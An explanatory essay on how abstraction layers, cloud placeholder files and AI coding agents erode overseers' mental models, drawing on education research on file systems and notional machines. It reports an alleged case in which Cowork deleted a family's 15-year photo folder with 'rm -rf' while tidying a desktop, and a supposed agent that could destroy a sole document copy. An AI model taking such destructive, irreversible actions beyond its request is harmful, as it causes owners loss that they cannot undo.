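# Abstraction layers that hide systems and the erosion of human overseers' mental models

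## What do abstraction layers hide, and why might an overseer need to know?

An abstraction layer is a part of a computer system that offers simple operations and hides the machinery that carries them out. For example, the Save command in a word processor puts a document in a folder without showing the writer which parts of which disk hold the data. Engineers stack these layers, building each on the operations of the one below, and almost nobody who uses a computer knows the whole stack.

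AI tools have recently added another abstraction layer. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits files and runs commands over many steps with little human input, so a person can now get work done in code, files and commands without looking at any of them. The result still needs an overseer, a person responsible for noticing and correcting failures of the AI system's work, who is often just whoever typed the request. Research with students, pilots, doctors and programmers has some bearing on whether overseers know enough about the hidden systems to do this, and whether they lose what they once knew.

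### From a chat request down to the disk

Suppose a user asks Cowork, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, to tidy a messy folder. Cowork gives the company's model Claude access to a folder that the user picks. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), the system then plans and carries out the work without waiting for instructions at each step, and reports progress as it goes. In Anthropic's *organize files by what's in them*, the screen shows a remark about the clutter, the line "Running command...", and a summary in which more than 180 items have become five clean folders. The chat window hides the command itself. At this level, the user can expect the outcome to fit the request but can't count on anything else.

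The agent sits beneath the chat window and decides what counts as clutter and which commands to run. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes this layer from older ones: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". (A process is a running program.) Programmers fix a program's behaviour before it starts, so people can read and test it first, whereas an agent works out its actions as it goes, so nobody can inspect them beforehand. Foster adds that people used to keep an accurate picture of what a computer was doing by issuing a request and watching the response. But an agent takes many of its steps while nobody is watching.

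The commands are themselves an abstraction layer. For example, "rm -rf" deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The deleted files don't go to the Trash, because the Trash is part of the graphical desktop, which the command bypasses.

The command passes the job to the operating system, whose file system organizes data into named files and nested folders. Programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) describes a file system as a way to pretend that a hard drive is something other than spinning magnetic platters with bits at certain locations. Programs rely on the file system to return whatever they last stored under a given name. The disk itself holds blocks of data and has no names or folders.

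Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, compare such layers to contracts because people on either side can rely on standard inputs and outputs without knowing in detail what happens in between. They also stress that the complexity remains. In the firms they discuss, it moves to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists whom users don't see. A bank can employ such specialists, but someone using such a system to tidy a home folder has to oversee it alone.

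### Leaks

Spolsky's main example is a pair of protocols that carry internet traffic. IP sends packets and may lose, garble or reorder them. TCP runs on top of IP, checks what arrives and resends missing packets, so a program using TCP can treat the connection as reliable. If somebody cuts the cable, resending doesn't help. If an overloaded hub drops some of the packets, everything still arrives, but very slowly. Spolsky generalized from cases like these to a law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when something it hides affects the result, so that the simple picture no longer predicts what happens.

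Network software lets programs treat a file on a distant machine as if it were local. Spolsky's essay also describes a mail system that looked for users' forwarding instructions in such files. When the file server went down, the mail system found no instructions, and a few messages disappeared.

The essay concludes that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". When code written by a tool fails, a programmer who never learned what the tool was hiding has no idea where to start.

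*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply posted on Michael Tsai's blog four days later, disputes this. On its view, an abstraction is a specification and cannot fail; either the implementation does not conform to it, or somebody chose the wrong one for the purpose. That is a fair point about blame, but the user is surprised either way. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes an objection that the law is "overly dogmatic". Software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, for instance, behaves the same whatever multiplication the processor has built in, and nobody could maintain a large program without abstractions. Spolsky's essay also gives only examples, without measuring how often leaks happen or how much harm they do. Those measurements matter because most people don't need to know about a layer that leaks harmlessly once in ten years.

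### A file that is in the list but not on the disk

Cloud folders are a leaky abstraction, and the leaks do cause people problems. Apple's iCloud Drive stores a person's files on Apple's servers and syncs them across devices. When the setting Optimise Mac Storage is turned on, a Mac frees space by evicting files. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Time Machine backs up iCloud Drive in Sonoma* (2024) explains that eviction removes a file's data from the disk but leaves its attributes and some extra metadata. The resulting "dataless file" keeps its name and its place in the folder, and the Finder, the Mac's file browser, marks it with a small cloud icon. Opening it normally makes the system download the data again, and the only sign of the download is a pause.

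In *Why iCloud Fails*, Borrill (2026) states the assumption that this arrangement breaks, which is that file listings are stable, meaning that every listed file will open later unless someone deletes or renames it first. Local file systems have behaved this way for decades, although the relevant standard never formally required it. In a cloud folder, a background process can remove a file's contents after a program has read the listing, and the download that should restore them may time out or fail.

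Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, does not download the missing contents of dataless files, so it cannot back them up. Many backup programs read from a snapshot, a frozen picture of the disk. According to *Backing Up Dataless Files*, a manual page for the rival program Arq, reading a dataless file inside a snapshot never triggers the download. Arq lets users choose whether to log an error for each such file, skip it silently, or read the live file, which forces the download. If they choose to skip silently, a backup can finish normally with the contents missing.

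Borrill also reports a February 2026 session in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked whether 72 files in a cloud folder had identical copies elsewhere, because the folder was being considered for deletion. It tried to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each original and each copy. It could read all the originals. Of the copies, ten matched (all made during that same session), three differed, and 59 could not be read, though listings had shown files there earlier in the session. One of the three mismatches was a 50-page document whose newest version existed only in the folder being considered for deletion. Borrill kept the folder, but an agent that took the listing as proof of a second copy would have destroyed that version.

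This is weaker evidence about iCloud in general than Borrill makes it. The agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that reached the cloud folder through a connection to the real one. Arq's manual says that downloads start only for a process in the logged-in user's own session, so a program running directly on the Mac might have got many of those files after a wait. Some of the 59 errors were permission errors, Borrill had no system logs to trace the cause, and the comparison test on an ordinary disk used only four files and a two-second delay. Borrill is also promoting a competing protocol. These weaknesses don't cast doubt on the basic mechanism, which Apple documents. *Getting Ready for Dataless Files* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes the company's technical note on files whose content "may not be available locally". Borrill says Cowork also runs in a virtual machine,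 so an overseer of such agents has to deal with that extra layer too.

### Mental models and conceptual models

A mental model is a person's own working picture of a system, which the person uses to predict and explain what it does. For most people the mental model of a folder is presumably something like a drawer: what is in the list is in the drawer. A conceptual model is an accurate description that people who know the system share, and against which one can judge a mental model. For the cloud folder it says that names and contents are separate things, and that the system may remove the contents and keep the name. (Teachers often work with something in between, a notional machine, which is a simplified account they make to bring out behaviour that learners cannot see.)

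An incomplete mental model can still be useful, but gaps in certain places matter. Bombich Software's *Where are my iCloud files?* (2026), a guide for customers from another backup maker, describes evicted files as empty placeholders of zero bytes. That description is enough to explain a failed backup. However, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2023), a dataless file keeps its recorded size, and only the space it takes up on the disk shrinks to almost nothing. A customer who searched for files with a listed size of zero might well find none and conclude that all was fine.

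### Detection, diagnosis and intervention

Oversight involves three jobs that require different knowledge. The first is detection, or noticing that something is wrong. It requires knowing that a file can be listed when its contents aren't on the disk, and that a backup's success message may cover only what was on the disk at the time. An overseer can then easily look for the cloud icon, check how much space a folder occupies (under 100 KB in total for the Eclectic Light Company's evicted test folder), or try restoring a few files. Without this knowledge, they would see nothing wrong until somebody needed a missing file.

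Finding out why something failed is harder, because one symptom can have several causes. Suppose a customer can't find a file on a backup disk. According to Bombich Software, nine times out of ten the file is in a hidden Library folder on that disk, because the iCloud Drive item in the Finder does not match how the files are arranged on disk. Otherwise, the Mac may have removed its local copy before the backup ran, or the backup program may exclude cloud folders. A person needs to know that all of these can happen before it makes sense to test for any of them. With agents, Foster notes, a failure may also come from a series of decisions that were each reasonable in context, so there is no single faulty step to find.

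Intervention is acting to limit or repair the damage. For an evicted file, that means downloading it before the next backup, which is simple once the overseer knows to do it. A case from February 2026 was harder to fix. According to the AI Incident Database, which records the case as an allegation, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photos. Detection and diagnosis took no skill, because the agent reported that its script had run "rm -rf" on the photo folder instead of an empty one, in a message Futurism quotes from a screenshot. Repair was harder because the Trash was empty and iCloud had already synchronised the deletion, according to dev.ua. Apple's support staff eventually helped recover the files through an iCloud feature. It would have helped Davidov to know about layers well below the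 chat window, specifically that deletion by command skips the Trash and that synchronisation copies deletions as well as files. Most sync services keep deleted data for only 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Backblaze silently redefines 'unlimited' backups*, so an overseer also has to act in time.

An overseer does not always need to know beforehand what an abstraction layer hides. *claude cowork file manager app* (Duke University, 2026) describes a small file-sorting app, built by Claude, that stopped when it reached files managed by iCloud. Claude identified the cause, and the app ran after the user moved the work to a folder outside iCloud. But the visible failure gave the user a reason to ask what was wrong, which an overseer would not have if a backup silently omitted files.

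Oversight competence is the knowledge and skill that detection, diagnosis and intervention require in a given system.

### Three ways to lack a model

A person may never have learned how a system works. In a comment on *Backblaze No Longer Backs Up Dropbox* (2025), a running post on Michael Tsai's blog, Ivan Drucker points out that macOS often turns on cloud storage for the Desktop and Documents folders during initial setup, and that some users do not know they have it. Those users can hardly have a mental model of eviction, in which the system removes a file's local copy and leaves its contents only in the cloud.

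The person may instead have learned it once, and the knowledge has faded. Skill decay is the loss of a skill or understanding through lack of use. For example, an administrator who used to restore files by hand every month, but has left the job to a tool for five years, might still remember that placeholders exist but not how to tell one from a real file.

The third possibility is that the person remembers correctly but the system has changed. Before macOS Sonoma, released in 2023, an evicted file left behind a hidden stub whose name began with a full stop, and scripts could avoid evicted files by skipping such names. Sonoma removed the stubs and lets evicted files keep their ordinary names, so scripts that use the old rule no longer skip them. Similarly, Backblaze, an online backup service, stopped copying Dropbox folders in 2025 and mentioned this only in its release notes. Rob Halliday,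 whom Tsai quotes, found out by accident. Backblaze later explained that files in these folders can look local when they are only placeholders, but Tsai observed that it was also leaving out files whose contents were fully on the disk. Gruber (2026), a writer on Apple products, called the whole thing "complicated and confusing". In a case like this, an overseer who wants to update a mental model has trouble finding a conceptual model to base the update on.

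A single failed test cannot show whether someone never learned how a system works, has forgotten, or has an outdated model of it. A survey of beginners can show that they never learned something, but it cannot measure loss. To show that understanding has faded, researchers need to know what the same people could do earlier. An outdated model produces answers that were right for a previous version. Teaching helps people who never learned, practice helps those who have forgotten, and those with outdated models need to be told what changed.

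### The question and two answers

Spolsky's argument, applied to agents, implies that hiding the lower layers leaves overseers unable to oversee. Abstractions leak, so failures in the hidden layers still reach the overseer, and only people who know how those layers work can make sense of them. On this view, a tool that does all the work also removes the chances to learn how they work. The opposing view is that people can safely do without knowing the lower layers. Hasan and colleagues note that programmers who write JavaScript, the language of web pages, do not need assembly language, which is close to the hardware, and that those who write assembly do not need semiconductor physics. Similarly, most programmers do not read their compilers' output.

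If the first answer is right, people who understand the hidden system should catch failures that others miss, and overseers who stop working with it directly should get worse at catching them. If the second is right, that difference should be small, or tools and specialists should be able to compensate for it.

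## What do students understand about files that their devices hide?

Some university teachers have found that their students cannot say where their own files are. Monica Chin collected several accounts in *File not found* (The Verge, September 2021). One came from Catherine Garland, an astrophysicist who was teaching an engineering course in 2017. Her students were using simulation software to model turbines for jet engines. According to the retelling in BCRF's *File not Found. Digital Fluency of new generations* (2022), they kept calling her over because the program could not find their files.

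Garland thinks of a file as stored in one particular folder, but the students had a different mental model. PC Gamer's *Students don't know what files and folders are, professors say* quotes Garland's remark from the article: "They see it like one bucket, and everything's in the bucket." Peter Plavchan, who teaches physics at George Mason University, described students with a thousand unsorted files on the desktop.

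Other teachers have similar stories. In *File systems*, a guide for beginners, Chen warns that many students may now find even the concept of a file difficult. In *human capital and filepaths* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2021), a university teacher reports that many students need individual help to find a file on their hard drive, but only once, and then they learn the system quickly. However, teachers mostly hear from students who get stuck, and none of these accounts gives the number who had no trouble.

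### Trees, paths and the bucket

A file system arranges folders as a tree. The tree starts at a root, as Kansas State University's *File System Basics* explains. Windows marks the root with a drive letter, usually C:\ for the main drive, while macOS and Linux use a single slash. Each folder can hold files and other folders. A path is the route from the root to a file. For example, the path C:\Users\Maya\turbines\blade.csv starts at drive C and goes through the folders Users, Maya and turbines to the file blade.csv.

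Programs usually find files by path. Suppose Maya's simulation has an instruction to open blade.csv that doesn't name a folder. The program looks only in its current working folder. If the browser saved the file to Downloads, the program reports that the file doesn't exist, even though Maya can see it on the screen. That message makes no sense to someone with the bucket model, because in that model a file is either in the bucket or not.

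People can go for years without needing the folder tree. Search finds a file from part of its name, a phone's photo app shows photos without folders, and many cloud apps open on a list of recent documents. Cloud storage also makes the tree less reliable, as the iCloud cases showed. CU Information Science's *Local File System* warns students that OneDrive can leave placeholders in a Windows Documents folder instead of the files themselves.

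The bucket model stops working when a person has to pass a file from one program to another. *Making Design Practices Visible to Young Learners* (2023) describes a small trial of a learning website with about 13 students. In one activity, only four students finished within the expected time, and five never finished. Their most common mistake was trying to upload a picture by clicking the share button in the program that displayed it, which would have been sensible on a phone. The students also did not know the terms "desktop" and "finder".

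### What 109 ninth-graders knew

Sebestyén (2020), in *Students' Knowledge in File Management After Elementary School*, tested 109 ninth-graders in two Hungarian schools. The students had just started secondary education and had not yet covered file management there. Several of the tasks concerned extensions, the file-name endings such as .docx or .csv that Windows uses to decide which program should open a file.

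| Task | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Say what a Windows warning about renaming a file means | 4.59% |
| Say how to convert a spreadsheet into a text file | 35.78% |
| Say what happens when you cut a file | 35.78% |
| Identify the types of listed files from their names and extensions | 37.31% |
| Judge statements about extensions, opening, editing and saving | 42.05% |
| Whole test | 32.34% |

The top three rows show the share of students who marked only the right answer. The figures for file types and for the whole test must be averages over many answers, since no student identified every file type and most identified two or three.

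In another task, students had to say what happens when someone double-clicks a document. They knew that it opens, but not that Windows first reads the extension, looks up the program that goes with it and starts that program.

The scoring was strict. Students could mark several answers in the renaming task, although only one was right, and 15.60% included the right one among their choices. That is still very low for a message that Windows shows to anyone who changes an extension.

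Sebestyén wrote several of the true-or-false statements to test the same piece of knowledge in different words. A student who had that knowledge should have got all of them right, and a student with a consistent but wrong mental model should have got the same ones wrong. But the answers hardly correlated (every correlation was below 0.4), and the correlations that did appear were unrelated to the knowledge the statements shared. Sebestyén concludes that the students' knowledge was fragmentary. Garland's students at least had the bucket as a mental model, whereas many of the Hungarian students may have had no working model of extensions at all, although single true-or-false items are noisy and 109 students is not a large sample for this kind of analysis.

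To explain why the students knew so little, Sebestyén points to File Explorer, the Windows file browser, which hides extensions by default. A student who only sees "report" has little chance to learn what .docx does. This explanation is plausible, particularly for the task on file types, but the study had no comparison group of students whose computers showed extensions.

Students may also have done badly because they were taught too little about files, judging by Sebestyén's own account of Hungarian schools. Compulsory computing lessons start in grade 6 with one class a week. A revision of the national curriculum cut classes from 9.5 to 5 but kept the same amount of material, and Sebestyén suspects that teachers neglect file management as a result. Students might therefore have done just as badly with every extension visible. Sebestyén's team was also about to test its own teaching method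 on some of these students, and a low starting score helps the case for a new method.

Sebestyén also argues that students overrate themselves, but the ratings and test scores came from different students. In a 2018 survey of about 3,200 children in grades 7 and 8, 79.06% rated their knowledge of file management as good, very good or excellent, and 32.64% chose excellent. The test was taken by ninth-graders, and when Sebestyén converted their results to the survey's scale, none reached level four, "very good". Nobody had established what test score should match a rating of "very good". To show overconfidence, a study would need ratings and scores from the same students, and even then self-ratings are a shaky measure.

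### When renaming looks like converting

Confusion about file extensions caused problems in May 2020, when American high school students took their Advanced Placement exams, which can earn them college credit, online. Students could photograph handwritten answers and upload the pictures as JPEG or PNG files. But iPhones save photos in HEIC format by default, which the exam portal did not accept.

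A file's format is the way its contents are arranged, and the extension is only a label for it. Renaming answer.heic to answer.png changes the label but not the format. The Verge's *Students are failing AP tests because the College Board can’t handle iPhone photos* (2020) describes Dave Spencer, who renamed a photo this way and successfully submitted it to a demo test. He did the same in the real calculus exam, and the next day he learned by email that the files were corrupted and he had to retake the test. The same thing happened to Everly Kai in a computer science exam.

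Csernoch (2021), in *The Stepchild of Informatics Education*, treats the affair as evidence that even strong students are digitally illiterate, and calls them overconfident and arrogant. That seems unfair to Spencer, who tested a method beforehand that only appeared to work. Other students failed for reasons that had little to do with understanding. One, Sean S., knew that the photo needed converting, but the conversion took over five minutes and time ran out before the upload finished. Education Week (2020) blames the College Board, which runs the exams, for allowing only five minutes for submission and for failing to prepare for technical problems that any teacher could have predicted. The College Board said that less than 1 percent of students could not submit in the first few days. Nobody reported how many of them misunderstood what renaming a file does.

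When someone changes a file's extension, Windows warns that the file may become unusable. Csernoch points out that the contents are intact and that a suitable program can still open them. Csernoch reports that students tend to believe the warning, yet when teachers ask them how to convert a file, they most often suggest changing its extension, which is hard to reconcile with that belief. Csernoch gives no counts and promotes the same teaching method as Sebestyén, so this is not independent support. Still, some students who failed Sebestyén's renaming task may have learned the wrong answer from Windows.

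### What students draw inside a device

Students' ideas about hardware are vague too. In *Draw Us How Smartphones, Video Gaming Consoles, and Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Look*, Pancratz and Diethelm (2020) asked 68 German secondary school students, aged 10 to 20, to draw the insides of these three devices. In 39% of the 204 drawings, the parts were not connected. Batteries were the most common label, in 99 drawings, while processors appeared in 21 and software in 11. Students mostly drew parts they touch or notice running out. The connections they drew often ran straight from cause to effect, for example from the volume button to the speaker, with nothing in between to process the signal.

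Some of the blank space between parts may only mean that a student did not bother to draw the wires. Where people think their data is matters more than where they think the processor sits, because an overseer of a file-sorting agent does not need to know the processor's location. Pancratz and Diethelm summarise earlier interviews by Brinda and Braun (2017), in which half of the students imagined that a smartphone keeps its data elsewhere, such as on a server or "a cloud up in the sky". One thought that data needs no space at all. The idea that data is kept elsewhere is partly right for a photo that the phone has uploaded, but a student who applies it to everything on the phone will see no reason to make a backup.

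### Did earlier students know more?

The teachers in Chin's article believed something had changed. The Hungarian test cannot confirm this, because nobody gave it to ninth-graders in 1995 or 2005, who might also have failed it.

Australian test data come closer to providing a comparison. Since 2005, Australia has tested samples of Year 6 and Year 10 students on ICT literacy, meaning skill with information and communication technology. Each round reuses some modules from earlier ones, which allows comparisons over time, according to *National Assessment Program ICT Literacy 2025 Public Report* (Friedman, O'Malley and colleagues, 2026). Students work partly in simulated software, where tasks can include saving a file to a particular location or transferring photos to another device.

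Year 10 students' digital literacy results have fallen. Education Matters' *Latest data reveals drop in digital literacy among year 10 students* gives average scores of 551 in 2005, 560 in 2008, 559 in 2011, 520 in 2014, 523 in 2017 and 503 in 2022. Australian Catholic University's *Only 37% of Year 10 students meet our national standards for digital skills* reports that 37% of students reached the proficient standard in 2025, down from 46% in 2022. Part of that last drop may be due to timing. O'Malley, Kambouris and colleagues (2026), in *National Assessment Program*, a technical report on the test, advise caution because students sat it in May instead of October, five months earlier in the school year.

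The steepest fall, between 2011 and 2014, came as phones and tablets were spreading. The School Curriculum and Standards Authority's *Report on the Fourth Cycle of the Triennial Assessment Program* looked for faults in the test or the sampling and found none that explained the fall. One explanation it offers is that mobile devices had shifted the emphasis from managing information to communicating, though it adds that there was little research on this. The timing fits that explanation, but the Australian test also covers presentations, spreadsheets, algorithms and online safety, so the average could drop without any change in what students know about files.

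The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), which tests eighth-graders on using computers to find and judge information, create things and communicate, also has no separate score for files or folders. IEA, the association that runs it, reports that in 2023 almost half of the students reached at least Level 2, where they show an understanding of the basics of computer use. No country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved. In the United States the average fell from 519 in 2018 to 482 in 2023, according to NCES's *U.S. Eighth-Graders’ Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024), and a quarter of students did not reach even Level 1. The pandemic disrupted schooling between the two American tests. Still, the results are good evidence against the idea that children pick up computing just by growing up with it.

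European surveys ask directly about files, but only about what people have done with them. Eurostat's *Computer skills in the EU27 in figures* (2012) reports that in 2011, 89% of people aged 16 to 24 had copied or moved a file or folder. Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026) gives 79.2% for 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one covers only girls aged 16 to 19 who use the internet, counts only the previous three months, and includes moving files in the cloud. Eurostat also assumes that people who have done something have the skill, but barely a third of Sebestyén's ninth-graders, who regularly used phones or computers, could say what cutting a file does.

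This evidence therefore concerns people who never learned a mental model, which is one of the three ways to lack one. That would be true even if perfect tests showed each cohort knowing less than the last, because each cohort is made up of different people, so the average can fall without anyone forgetting anything.

### What search can and cannot do

Students who never learned about folders may not be missing much. Garland has started using search to find files, as the students do, and concluded, "I don’t even need these subfolders". Plavchan suspected that an earlier generation of professors had been just as shocked by students who could not solder a chip onto a motherboard. Both remarks support the view that people can safely ignore the lower layers.

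It is less clear that young people rely on search. For *Search is the future?* (2019), Bergman, Israeli and Whittaker asked 289 people to retrieve 1,557 of their own shared files. Participants over fifty searched more than four times as often as those in their twenties, who mostly went through the folders. The researchers suggest that older people forget where they put things. *Improved search engines and navigation preference in personal information management*, an earlier study by Bergman, Beyth-Marom and colleagues, found that better search software on Windows and Mac computers had few effects on how people reached their files. Today's students are younger than the people who were in their twenties in 2019, so the habit may have changed since. Still, teachers' impressions are not enough evidence that good search engines taught a generation to ignore folders.

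The kind of device may matter more than the user's generation. Bergman and Yanai (2018), in *Personal information retrieval*, had the same 57 people retrieve files and emails on both phones and PCs. They succeeded less often and worked less efficiently on phones. Because each person used both devices, a difference between generations cannot explain the result. However, the study measured how well people found things, not what they understood about where those things were.

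Search also shows an overseer where a file is, but not whether other programs can still find it. Suppose Maya asks an agent like Cowork to tidy up, and it moves blade.csv from the turbines folder into a new data folder. Maya searches for the file, finds it, and has no reason to think anything is wrong. But the simulation still uses the old path, so its next run will produce a "file not found" error.

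## How do teachers explain machinery that learners cannot see?

To explain Maya's error message, a teacher could draw the folder tree on a whiteboard, point to the folder where the simulation is running, and ask her to find blade.csv from there. The drawing leaves out almost everything about how a disk stores data, but it shows why the program can't find a file that she can. It is a notional machine, a kind of simplified account that programming teachers have used since the 1970s.

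### Logo in Edinburgh

Du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk coined the term "notional machine" in 1981, after work in Edinburgh on teaching Logo, a programming language for beginners. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* (Fincher, Jeuring et al., 2020), the report of a working group that included du Boulay, describes how little those learners could see. They typed on teletypes that printed everything on paper instead of a screen, and Logo ran on a mainframe in the basement.

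The Edinburgh manual relied on drawings. One showed a command as a worker whose ears took in input values, whose hands did the job and whose mouth spoke the results. Another divided the computer into working memory, where a child's new procedures could run, and long-term storage, which kept them for the next session only if the child saved them.

A notional machine, as originally defined, is the "idealised model of the computer implied by the constructs of the programming ...". By this definition, someone learning Logo studies a Logo machine, which differs from a BASIC machine even if both languages run on the same mainframe. The model had to be simple enough to learn but complete enough for the programs beginners wanted to write.

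The Edinburgh team was trying to teach mathematics through Logo, with some success. It did not set out to compare notional machines with other ways of teaching programming. Some of the children and trainee teachers found Logo harder than the researchers expected, despite the drawings.

### What teachers present and what learners believe

The term later spread, but people used it loosely. Fincher and colleagues went through 226 papers that mention notional machines and found that only about half defined them. Many papers also mixed up the teacher's explanation with whatever the learner ends up believing. The working group therefore proposed four characteristics:

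- **Pedagogical purpose.** A notional machine is for teaching, so it simplifies. The formal rules of a programming language don't count unless someone uses them to teach.
- **Function.** It draws attention to something that learners would not otherwise notice.
- **Focus.** It deals with a particular aspect of programs, or of the computer as a place where people build, run and store them. An influential earlier review by Sorva had only covered running programs. The wider definition lets in Maya's folder tree.
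- **Representation.** It shows its subject in some form that emphasises certain things and ignores others. A drawing or an animation will do, and so will a spoken comparison such as "a variable is like a box".

A mental model, by contrast, belongs to the learner. Fincher and colleagues expect it to start out incomplete and imprecise. It may then move towards the teacher's notional machine, and perhaps later towards the conceptual model that experts share, or it may do neither. A teacher can draw an accurate folder tree while a student still believes that all the files sit in one bucket. So a syllabus or a company's training slides can show what overseers were taught, but not what they now think the system does.

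A notional machine can simplify by leaving things out or by adding things that aren't there. One of the 43 examples the working group collected compares variables to parking spaces. The comparison is familiar but adds a false detail, because a car that moves leaves its old space empty, whereas copying a value leaves the original in place. A teacher who uses the comparison has to hope students don't take it too far.

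### Boxes and labels

A variable is a name that a program uses for a value. A learner who pictures each variable as a box will read `b = a` as copying whatever is in box a into box b. If a Python program runs `a = 5`, then `b = a`, then `a = 7`, this learner will correctly say that b is still 5, because the second line copied 5 into b and the last line only refilled box a.

The next example uses a shopping list. The lines are `a = ["milk"]`, then `b = a`, then `a.append("eggs")`, which adds eggs to the list. Afterward b contains milk and eggs, although the same reasoning predicts only milk. The line `b = a` gave the existing list a second name instead of copying it, so a change made through either name shows up under both.

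In a better picture for this case, names are labels tied to objects. The line `b = a` ties a second label to the object labeled `a`, `append` changes that object, and a line such as `a = 7` moves the label `a` to a different object. The third program in the table builds a new list instead of changing the old one.

| Program | b, thinking of boxes | b, thinking of labels | b in Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
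| `a = 5`, `b = a`, `a = 7` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `a = ["milk"]`, `b = a`, `a.append("eggs")` | milk | milk, eggs | milk, eggs |
| `a = ["milk"]`, `b = a`, `a = a + ["eggs"]` | milk | milk | milk |

The box picture gets two out of three right, and someone who mostly works with numbers could use it for years without trouble. But they would misread a script in which an agent had written `backup = files` and then `files.clear()`. They would think `backup` still held a copy of the list, when both names refer to the same list, which is now empty.

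The label picture has limits too. In Python, `a += ["eggs"]` looks like an abbreviation of `a = a + ["eggs"]`, but for lists it changes the existing list, so if b labels the same list, b changes as well. Learners can't work this out from the label picture, so they need an extra rule.

Fincher and colleagues describe teachers who begin with boxes and switch to tables and ID numbers when they reach this topic. *Notional Machines and Programming Language Semantics in Education* (Guzdial, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2019 seminar at which Kathi Fisler compared two ways of tracing programs that have structured data but no reassignment. One replaces each name with its value, and the other replaces it with the value's address in memory. In a preliminary study, each had advantages in some contexts. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a notional machine is correct without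 saying which questions a person will use it to answer.

### Misconceptions that survive the exam

Eckert and Kautz (2026), in *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, distinguish errors, difficulties and misconceptions, which people often confuse. An error is a single mistake in working out what a program does. A difficulty is the gap in understanding or faulty way of thinking that produces errors. A misconception is a difficulty based on a specific wrong mental model. Their taxonomy draws on earlier literature and on their own tests and interviews with students in introductory courses.

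Conditionals run some lines only if a condition is true, and students misunderstand them in many ways. Some believe that every branch runs, whether or not its condition is true. Others think the program can run more than one branch of an "else if" chain. Some think that a false condition ends the program or sends it back to the beginning.

Eckert and Kautz sort these by the concept the student hasn't understood, because different difficulties can produce the same answer. Suppose a condition is false and the line after the conditional prints "done". One student thinks the false condition has ended the program, and another thinks the "done" line belongs to the conditional. Both will wrongly say that the program prints nothing, so a teacher who marks only the answer can't tell which explanation each student needs.

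They also argue that a misconception doesn't have to be stable. A beginner with no prior knowledge may make up a rule on the spot to answer a question, which would fit the scattered answers Sebestyén got about file extensions. The taxonomy doesn't measure how common each misconception is, and outside researchers haven't yet tried to classify students' answers with it.

*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) reviews older studies suggesting that wrong mental models are common even among people who pass a course. Bayman and Mayer tested 30 undergraduates on nine BASIC statements after all of them had successfully completed a six-hour self-study course. The share of students with a fully correct model ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the statement, with a median of 27%.

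Ma and colleagues studied the shopping-list problem in Java, where assignment can also give one object two names. Only 17% of students had a model that worked consistently at the end of their first year. Half of the rest were consistently wrong, and the other half were inconsistent.

Ma and colleagues found a strong correlation between having a workable model and doing well in the final exam, but many students without one also did well. They could do so because the box picture gives the right answer to many exam questions. A pass shows that a student could answer the questions on the exam, but an overseer may well face different ones.

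### Does showing the machinery help?

There is little evidence that notional machines improve learning. In the review by Fincher and colleagues, 72% of the papers cited notional machines as background or motivation, and only 27% identified a particular one or used one in teaching. Most of that 27% evaluated something, but none tested the general idea, and few studies compare one notional machine with another. Fincher and colleagues cite theories of learning which suggest that concrete examples and simple presentations should help with abstract ideas. These theories give a reason to expect a benefit, but nobody has measured its size.

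Program visualisation tools make some of the machinery visible. Python Tutor, for example, lets a learner step forwards and backwards through a program while it shows the current variables and objects. Someone who ran the shopping-list program in it would see two names for one list.

People use program animation tools in different ways. Feitelson describes an eye-tracking study by Bednarik and Tukiainen of people working with Jeliot 3, which animates running programs. One group, averaging about six years of programming experience, read the code first, guessed what it did, and ran one or a few animations to check. Another group, with about a year and a half of experience, ran the animations to find out what the program did. The study doesn't show which habit teaches more. Still, a person who only watches never has to predict anything, so they may not find out that their mental model is wrong.

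Teaching learners about the layer below does not always correct their mental models either. In *Experience report*, Johnson, Mcquistin and colleagues (2022) expected students to develop a correct model of Python programs by building low-level versions of them. The exercise revealed misconceptions, but these stopped students from connecting the two levels, so their models stayed wrong. This is one report from one setting, but it counts against the hope that showing people what is underneath an abstraction will make them understand it.

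Part of the trouble may be that drawings and comparisons are vague. *SimpliPy* (2025) proposes a notional machine with exact mathematical rules for a limited part of Python, which students apply to the code in front of them. That should leave less room for misreading but give students more to learn at the start.

### How beginners picture a language model

AI tools have given teachers new machinery to explain. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, continues the text it is given. For *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), Nguyen, Babe and colleagues asked 120 American students who had taken one programming course to describe small programs in English. Codex, an OpenAI model, then wrote the code under the name Charlie. The researchers then asked the students how they imagined Charlie worked.

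The largest group, 46 of the 120 students, thought Charlie picked out keywords. Thirty of them were no more specific, while the other 16 thought Charlie used the keywords to fetch matching code from a database or dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lookup was the most common mental model, which is a generous interpretation because only those 16 students described it. Only 19 students named a language model such as ChatGPT or Codex.

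The keyword model had some value. One student correctly noticed that more technical wording gave better control over the result, though the actual reason is that programmers wrote most of Codex's training text. A lookup table could also explain why Codex sometimes returned the same wrong program after a student edited the request, since the keywords might not have changed.

Comparing Codex to a dictionary cannot explain why the same request can produce different programs. In 107 cases, students resubmitted a request unchanged, and in 86 of them Codex produced a substantially different program. Codex picks its output partly at random, favouring likelier text, so another attempt may work where the first one failed, as happened eight times. A dictionary gives the same entry every time, so a student who thought of Codex as one would have had no reason to try again.

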